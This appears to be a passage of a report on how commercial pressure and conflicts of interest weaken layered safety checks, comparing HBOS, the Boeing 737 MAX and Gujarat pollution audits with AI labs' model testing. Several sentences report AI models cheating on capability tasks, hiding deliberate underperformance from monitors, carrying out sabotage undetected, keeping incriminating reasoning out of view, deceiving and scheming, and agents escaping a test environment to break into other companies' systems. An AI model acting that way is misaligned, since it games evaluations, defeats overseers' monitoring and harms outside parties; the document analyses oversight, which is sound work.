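KPMG, HBOS's external auditor, had concerns about the culture and controls in the bank's corporate division, but told the FSA that HBOS's governance was good and its framework better than elsewhere. Another accounting firm, PwC, had reported in 2004 that it was impressed by the committees on which non-executives oversaw risk in each division. Both firms had formed their favourable opinions partly by sitting in on committee meetings, so the opinions were less independent than they looked. A witness told the inquiry that those committees were ineffective, that staff tried to settle issues before the meetings, and that real challenge wasn't possible.

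The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors in the UK, then put off investigating KPMG's audit of HBOS until the inquiry into the bank had finished. Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee called this a "serious mistake". The FRC's *KPMG Audit plc's audit of HBOS plc* (2016) announced preliminary enquiries into matters including whether KPMG had properly considered the bank's ability to stay in business. The FRC closed the case in 2017 after finding no realistic prospect of a ruling against the firm.

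In the years after the merger, HBOS's supervisor, the FSA, identified several of the weaknesses that later sank the bank, including its reliance on market funding and the risk that its controls wouldn't keep up with its growth, but didn't follow through. The FSA generally relied on a bank's own management and control functions, and the Parliamentary Commission found that it took too much comfort from reports by third parties whose interests differed from its own. It was also under sustained political pressure to regulate with a "light touch" and protect the UK's competitive position. The FCA and PRA doubt that its leaders would have proposed anything much tougher before the summer of 2007. James Crosby, HBOS's chief executive until 2006, also sat on the FSA's board, though the inquiry found no evidence that he used this position to influence the bank's supervision.

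HBOS's checks failed through both a common cause and a cascade. The common cause was a long economic boom, which made fast growth look safe to directors, investors and regulators. The cascade began with Group Risk and internal audit, which didn't examine the quality of lending. The directors relied on what these two told them, and the FSA relied on the bank's management and controls. Another committee reading the same reports would have added little unless someone also examined the loans.

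The FCA and PRA concluded that HBOS's governance was broadly appropriate in design but failed in practice, while the Commission concluded that the weakness of Group Risk was "a matter of design, not accident". This disagreement matters for defenders of the three lines. If the FCA and PRA are right, a bank could keep the same structure and run it better, but if the Commission is right, HBOS never had a working second line to implement.

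HBOS's board was typical in size and structure for a large UK bank, but its corporate division lost proportionately more than any other major UK bank's, so structure alone can't explain the losses. The Commission found that risk staff had low standing across the industry, not only at HBOS. It didn't expect a change in the organisation chart to be enough, and it recommended making it impossible to dismiss a chief risk officer without the non-executive directors' agreement, and making named directors personally responsible for protecting the independence of risk, compliance and audit.

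### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Boeing, the pressure came from a competitor. Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and by the following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to order it in large numbers. Boeing responded by updating its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Part of the 737 MAX's appeal was that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training. Boeing agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million a plane if Southwest's 737 pilots did need it.

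The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger the original version repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

The most detailed public investigation is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee staff found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's employees under heavy pressure over cost and schedule. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't share this result with the Federal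 Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and kept assuming that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, but Boeing didn't change the design.

The next check relied on "authorised representatives", employees whom the FAA lets aircraft makers appoint to do certification work on its behalf. The company still pays their salaries. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied reported possible undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

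The FAA depended on Boeing for much of what it knew about the 737 MAX. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA certification staff were unaware of the change. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation regulators, found that the FAA had too little knowledge of MCAS, and too little involvement, to make an independent assessment.

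Competition was a common cause of failure at Boeing, weakening both its engineering decisions and the judgement of its authorised representatives. It affected the FAA mostly through a cascade, because the FAA had delegated checks to those representatives, who were under the same pressure as the engineers. The FAA's later conduct doesn't fit this explanation as well. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA then had the information and the power to ground the aircraft, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, expecting its warning to pilots to contain the risk in the meantime. The second crash happened about three months after the analysis.

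The FAA doesn't employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates some of the checking. It had done this for decades, during which flying became much safer. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but in December 2020 it passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the individual representatives and barring companies from interfering with their work.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

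The HBOS and 737 MAX cases are famous because they ended in disaster, and so much went wrong in both that nobody can say how much each failure contributed. The strongest causal evidence on whether it matters who pays the checker comes from checks on industrial pollution in Gujarat.

Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions and submitted a report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the financial crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards noted a widely held view that they had a conflict of interest because the companies whose products they rated usually paid them.

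Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made several changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so their income no longer came from the plant.
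- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, a step known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system and found that the usual audits were not very honest. Auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limits. For particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

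Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary). This fall was modest, and most of it came from the heaviest polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish with penalties that could include closure. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator read them and had the power to act.

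The experiment can't show what central payment would have achieved alone, because it also changed how auditors were chosen and how likely they were to be caught misreporting. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might still have filed invented readings if nobody repeated the measurements. The results do show that outside auditors can be formally separate from a company and still give it the results it wants, and that changing their incentives can largely stop this.

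### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

Gujarat's back-checks worked because the second team could test the same chimney with the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no such settled standard. A model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities depends on the tools and instructions the testers give it and on how long they keep trying. Two honest teams can therefore get different results, and a low score might come from a safe model or from a weak attempt. That makes it much harder for a second team to tell whether the first was careless, biased or just less skilled.

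Licensing is another difference. The UK can discipline auditors, and an aircraft can't legally carry passengers in the US until the FAA has certified it. AI evaluators have no comparable licence to lose if they do poor work, and a lab generally doesn't need a licensed evaluator's approval to release a model. Licensing would not be enough, because KPMG and the FAA both had formal authority and professional standards and their checks still failed. But it gives someone outside the company a way to punish evaluators for poor work, and it makes it harder for the company to skip the check.

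The evaluators are also far smaller than the companies they assess. KPMG is one of the world's four largest accounting networks and has many thousands of clients, so it can lose one without serious harm. METR and Apollo Research are small research organisations, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. If one of those companies stops cooperating, an evaluator loses a large part of what it exists to study.

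## How the race to release shortens every check at once

OpenAI scheduled the launch of GPT-4o for 13 May 2024 because it knew that Google would announce new AI features at a developer conference the next day. Citing anonymous sources, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) report in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that safety staff had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at their request, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she told them the date could not change. OpenAI disputes this account and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

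A fixed release date shortens the checks because they come last. Suppose a lab plans four weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and training runs three weeks late. The safety team now has one week. The risk committee reads the team's results, so it gets whatever remains of that week after the tests. An external evaluator has to finish in the same week for its findings to affect the launch. The directors can step in only if they hear of a problem in time, and nobody has much to tell them until the last day or two.

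A rushed release can shorten every check at once without anyone meaning to weaken them, even when the checks have separate managers and budgets. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's preparedness staff knew the schedule for the GPT-4o tests would be tight, so they warned the Safety Advisory Group in advance that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

Delaying a release also costs a lab money, and the lab can estimate how much. According to a post published by Willison (2026), labs recoup much of the cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts 16 weeks and rivals don't slow down, four more weeks of testing use up a quarter of it in exchange for a better chance of finding a flaw that may not exist.

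### Three testers and one week

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and a tester needs four weeks on average to find it. If the tester is as likely to find it on one day as on any other, the chance of finding it within t weeks is

1 − e^(−t/4)

where e is about 2.718. A tester with 12 weeks misses the flaw 5% of the time, and a tester with one week misses it 78% of the time. Now suppose three testers work separately, with the same window:

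| Testing window | One tester misses the flaw | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 5% | 0.01% |
| 4 weeks | 37% | 5% |
| 1 week | 78% | 47% |

Cutting the window from 12 weeks to one makes each tester about 16 times as likely to miss the flaw, but makes all three nearly 4,000 times as likely to miss it together. These figures assume the four-week average. A different average would change them, but the chance of all three missing the flaw would still rise by a larger factor than the chance of any one missing it.

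As with the calm and pressured releases, the testers' misses become correlated when some releases get longer windows than others. If half of a lab's releases get 12 weeks and half get one week, 24% of flaws get past all three testers, compared with the 7% expected if their misses were independent.

The formula also implies that a lab might make up for lost time with more testers or better tools. Three testers with one week each do as well as one tester with three weeks, so 36 testers could do in one week what three do in 12. If better tools cut the average time to find the flaw from four weeks to a little over two days, one week of testing would be as good as 12 weeks were before.

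This works only if the testers search independently and can start immediately. Thirty-six people running the same test are closer in effect to one tester than to 36 independent ones. If testers need a week to learn how a new model behaves and adapt their tools to it, they will find nothing in a one-week window, however many of them there are.

### How long testers have had

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing before its 2023 release, while testers had only days with o3, a reasoning model due out that month. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. Sources said OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests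 in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week.

According to Windows Central's account of the same report, both OpenAI's safety staff and outside groups had "just days" for testing. This is the most direct evidence of a common cause, because the shorter window affected internal and external checks at the same time. Windows Central also reports that GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found two months into testing, so a team that had only days would probably have missed them.

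Accounts differ slightly on how long the safety teams had to test GPT-4o. Kahn and colleagues' source said nine days, while the Post reported that testers fitted the evaluations into a single week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". He said the team had afterwards agreed not to do it that way again.

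The team had tried to prepare by holding dry runs and lining up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, it also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because it let the company act on bad news without missing its launch date, but it could help only if the tests found the problem within the week.

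Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had not fully completed or verified its safety testing when GPT-4o launched, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. According to their source, a researcher later found that GPT-4o might pose a "high" risk on persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had said it would not release a model with a high rating. The company replied that the later tests used a flawed method and that its original "medium" rating was correct. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff were still settling the persuasion rating after the launch, and a longer testing period might have let them settle it beforehand.

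A similar dispute arose over o1, which OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. Many of Murati's teams thought it wasn't ready, but Altman pushed for a quick launch, partly to impress investors. The team that refines a model's answers to make them safer and more helpful was still working on o1 after its release. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of the board's SSC, defended the decision and said the release demonstrated rigorous evaluations. Their support shows that the committee did not share the staff's objections, but it doesn't tell us how long its members had to consider them.

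Outside evaluators have sometimes had more time. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the versions and information that OpenAI provided but not how long METR had them. METR published its results on 26 June 2026, 13 days before the public launch, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* dates to 9 July.

| Model | Time for testing | Who had it | Source |
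|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Testers in general | The Decoder, from the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week or nine days | OpenAI's safety staff | Sun Journal, from the Washington Post; Kahn and colleagues |
| o3 (April 2025) | Days | Internal and outside testers | The Decoder and Windows Central, from the Financial Times |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Four weeks | METR | METR |
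| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Not stated; results published 13 days before public launch | METR | METR; Center for AI Safety |

These figures don't all measure the same thing, since GPT-4's six months cover testing of every kind, while GPT-4o's week covers one set of tests for catastrophic risk. The testing periods also didn't shrink steadily. METR had longer with GPT-5 than testers reportedly had with o3. All five models are OpenAI's, whose staff have talked to journalists a good deal, so we can't tell from the table whether its rivals test for longer.

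More time would not have solved every problem. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

### Automated tests and checks after release

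OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners" on GPT-4o, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams and committed to allowing more time in future. The Financial Times published its report on o3 nine months later.

By then OpenAI was arguing instead that it could test faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated tests. Automation partly answers the concern, because a program can try thousands of requests overnight, and finding flaws faster counts fully in a lab's favor under the formula above. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed.

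Other tests are harder to rush. OpenAI had committed to giving models extra training on dangerous material to find out how much harm a determined attacker could do with them, which requires special datasets and outside experts. The Decoder relays that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gave a result from this kind of test for GPT-4o but none for newer models. The company replied that no agreed standard requires such tests, and that it follows best practice and explains its methods openly.

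OpenAI also saves time by testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete, so the safety team can start before the final model exists. A former technical employee called it bad practice to rely on checkpoints, since the company may release something different from what it tested. OpenAI says the checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models. If so, early testing does give the safety team more time, but somebody still has to check in the final days before release that the last changes did no harm.

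When asked about the cut in testing time, OpenAI's spokesperson referred the newsletter Obsolete to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since added checks at other points. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff could not use Astra until it had passed alignment tests, and OpenAI restricted internal use for an initial period. Since the model's release in September 2026, automated monitors have checked for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools.

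Unlike the other layers, monitoring after release has no deadline. A rival's launch can't shorten it, so even a mediocre monitor might catch flaws that every hurried tester missed. But it can detect a problem only once the model is in use, when some of the harm may already have happened. Astra can also get past such monitors. When OpenAI instructed it to evade them in tests, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, and its alignment tests overall found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But it also found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in the written reasoning that its monitors read.

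### Safeguards that depend on what a rival does

Competition can also lower the standard a lab's checks apply. Suppose a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Anyone who wants to misuse AI can now use the rival's model, so the lab may reason that strict safeguards on its own model would frustrate customers without making the world much safer.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a kind of capability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability of that kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

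Anthropic's policy of July 2026 lets the company make a similar argument from marginal risk, but if its case relies heavily on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report in advance. This approval is an additional check on relaxing a safeguard. It is most useful if the directors have time to test the claim about the rival, but they would probably have to do so while the rival was winning customers.

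These clauses make some sense, because keeping a dangerous capability out of one more product may achieve little if it is already freely available. But another model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting past each of two companies' safeguards, the chance of getting past at least one is 19%, nearly double the risk with one model.

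The clauses also link companies whose checks are otherwise separate. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer sets a minimum for its safeguards, but the least careful lab determines how high that minimum is. Within a lab, the safety team, the committee and the directors would all apply the lowered standard, so each could do its job properly and still approve a model it would have rejected a month earlier.

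### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams will be when they race to build AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Halving e to 0.5 raises the safety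 level to 0.4. Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can giving teams better information about one another's capabilities. The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas labs release models repeatedly and can withdraw one that proves dangerous. It also treats each team as a single decision-maker, with no board or evaluator that might disagree.

### The people in the race ask for a way to slow it

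*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in late July and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary.

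The signatories included senior leaders as well as junior staff. Among them were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, added a personal comment that new models could soon arrive every couple of weeks, each raising the stakes if something went wrong. He worried that work on the risks might not keep up. If models arrived that often, a four-week testing window would be longer than the gap between them.

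Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. Here a lab defects by racing ahead. The letter is some evidence against a bleak reading of the race, because senior people at rival companies said publicly that they wanted a way out despite the competition. But they asked for tools that don't yet exist, and signing the letter didn't commit any of their employers to slow down or test for longer.

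OpenAI did pause training for a while that month. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the company had to do so after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and another company. A slowdown is harder to explain when nothing has gone wrong.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the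 numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

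Anthropic gave up time in a close race less than two weeks after its shares began trading on the stock market, so a fixed schedule does not always prevail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that competition can raise standards. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because labs compete for researchers as well as customers.

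The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to do little to slow AI as a whole. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The group expected more from another of Amodei's promises. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used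 the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), who wants a slowdown, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Six weeks is a long time for a security team, so a delay of that length could help the people checking dangerous AI even if it barely changes when that AI arrives. For testers, the benefit depends on when the delay comes. Adding six weeks to the one-week testing window in the earlier example would cut the chance that all three testers miss the flaw from 47% to about 0.5%. But Anthropic put its six weeks before pretraining, so the delay will lengthen the testing window only if the company also moves the release date back by more than the time lost to any delays in training.

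One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural break between training runs and was using its computers for something else. Another thought an employee would probably expose the announcement if it were a cover for racing ahead. Outsiders could check the 14-day rule more easily if Anthropic published the dates when it finished training each model and began using it for research.

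### The lawsuit over slowing down

A lab that slows down alone is the only one to lose by it, so the obvious remedy is for the labs to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued in a federal court in California to stop the labs from doing so. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they sued on behalf of all paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States. The plaintiffs claim that the four companies broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, by agreeing to slow AI development, and that the agreement would give subscribers less for their money.

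The plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier. A central difficulty for their case is showing that any of this amounts to an agreement, since competitors can legally share an opinion or even make the same decision independently.

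The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement, which they call an illegal "shortcut." They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, as Anthropic later did, and they accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that leaving AI safety to self-serving deals between powerful companies would itself be dangerous. He has a point, because although an agreed minimum testing time could protect the public, companies could also use an agreement to hold back a competitor or put off expensive improvements.

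Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, where he asked the US government to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think the labs had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The lawsuit makes it riskier to follow Altman's advice, at least for any step that requires rivals to agree on a schedule.

A law that set a minimum testing window for every lab would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to reach an agreement and no lab would fall behind the others by complying. But in September President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would give the companies an antitrust exemption.

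## How shared money reaches staff, directors and evaluators

A late release costs a lab money. OpenAI and Anthropic pay staff partly in shares, so a safety researcher, a member of the risk committee and a senior executive can all own part of the same company. If a delay lowers the company's value, they all lose money at the same time, including those whose job is to ask for the delay.

### What safety staff own

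The spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put some of these holdings on record. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, estimated in court that his stake was worth about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion, so he owned roughly 0.8% of the company.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, confirmed under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million, American Bazaar reports. Achiam also testified that in 2018 he told Musk, in front of 50 or 60 colleagues, that rushing to build advanced AI was reckless. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to give him, so he would have far more to lose by saying something similar about OpenAI today. Achiam and Sutskever are not typical, since Achiam joined early and Sutskever is a founder.

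Staff usually earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting. Suppose a researcher joins with a grant of shares worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. After two years she owns half of the shares, and she loses the other half if she resigns or the company dismisses her. If the share price has tripled, the half she would lose is worth $6 million.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, because they don't trade on a stock exchange. Labs get around this through tender offers, arranged sales in which employees and early holders sell shares to investors. OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. Anthropic allowed an employee sale at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026, according to Caproasia. The company chooses the date, and the price depends on what investors think of the company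 at the time. A scandal or a cancelled launch just before the sale would therefore hurt every seller at once. OpenAI was preparing such a sale when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

A stock-market listing replaces these occasional sales with a daily price. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and that staff could sell 10% of their holdings that day. Their wealth still depended on the company through the other 90%. Suppose a safety organisation has 100 people who each hold $10 million in shares. If a delayed launch lowered the price by 5%, they would lose $50 million between them, while an outside evaluator with no shares would lose nothing.

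We can't infer from these financial ties what any of them would decide. Sutskever voted to remove Altman in 2023 after about a year of concern over his leadership, although the decision put his own stake at risk. He backed Altman's return days later, and told the court that he hadn't wanted OpenAI "to be destroyed". Someone might say that to protect a fortune or because they cared about the company's mission. Many of the lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* must have done so despite owning shares.

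### What directors own and who else they work for

Altman, who is a director as well as the chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The nonprofit's tax return for that year put his pay at $76,001. But the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees him, received about 26% of the company when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a stake then worth around $130 billion. The directors on the SSC sit on the Foundation's board, so they act for a charity whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. They can't keep that money for themselves, but if OpenAI's value falls, the Foundation has less to give away.

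Some directors also have businesses of their own. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation, co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service agents on other companies' AI models. Zico Kolter, who has chaired the SSC, co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells security testing for AI models and has worked with OpenAI. Sierra gains when better models arrive sooner and Gray Swan gains when labs spend more on testing, so the two directors' business interests differ.

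Anthropic tried to keep money out of the choice of directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to consist of "financially disinterested" trustees. The trust elects four of the seven directors. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three.

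The trust's majority is limited, however, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Both groups own shares, so the people with the largest financial interest in the company can overrule trustees who have none. Trustees with no financial interest can also elect directors who have one. Listed companies often pay directors partly in shares, and US rules require them to publish each director's pay and holdings. The Foundation has to report its directors' pay in its tax returns, but these typically appear long after the decisions an outsider would want to examine.

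### Who pays the evaluators

METR runs on donations and says it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It has accepted free model access and computing credits, which give a lab a way to reward or punish METR without paying it.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. It agreed to place staff inside the company for six weeks from early December 2026 to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment, but that OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. The two plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled its details. Transluce might fear losing that project if OpenAI dislikes the results of the first. It does keep editorial control of its report, subject to restrictions on confidential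 material.

Transluce also has a product, Docent, for analysing how AI agents behave. A lab that paid for Docent would be a customer of its own evaluator. For other evaluators, selling to labs is the main business. The security company Irregular raised $80 million in 2025 in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has invested in both Irregular and labs that Irregular evaluates.

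Donations can also connect an evaluator to a lab. Apollo Research started in 2023 with grants from donors including Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. This is a much weaker link than Anthropic paying Apollo, and a donor who worries about AI risk may want to hear about a lab's problems more than anyone. But an outsider who checked only whether a lab had paid the evaluator would miss the connection.

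Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't have this problem because taxpayers fund them. But they still depend on labs for early access to models, and they answer to governments that want a successful AI industry. HBOS's supervisor was also a public body, and politicians pressed it to regulate with a light touch.

Each of these arrangements creates a conflict of interest that gives an evaluator a reason to shade its judgement. Proving that it did so takes other evidence, and sometimes that evidence suggests it did not. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it deceived and schemed so often that Apollo advised against using it even inside the company. Apollo gave this advice even though it depended on Anthropic for access to the model. Anthropic published the advice in its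 own report on Claude Opus 4 and said it had since largely fixed the problem.

That case shows that a dependent evaluator can be blunt, but it was a fairly easy test of Apollo's independence. The criticism concerned an early version, so Anthropic could publish it without giving up a launch. An evaluator that objected to the finished model in the final week before launch would be asking much more of Anthropic. Nobody has run an experiment like the one in Gujarat to measure how much such incentives change AI evaluators' reports.

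### Who owns the labs

Anthropic's ownership is the better documented of the two because the company has just gone public. In its initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. The price implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May and $380 billion in February, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Staff who kept their shares in February made large gains, though the share price rose proportionally less than the valuation because Anthropic issued new shares.

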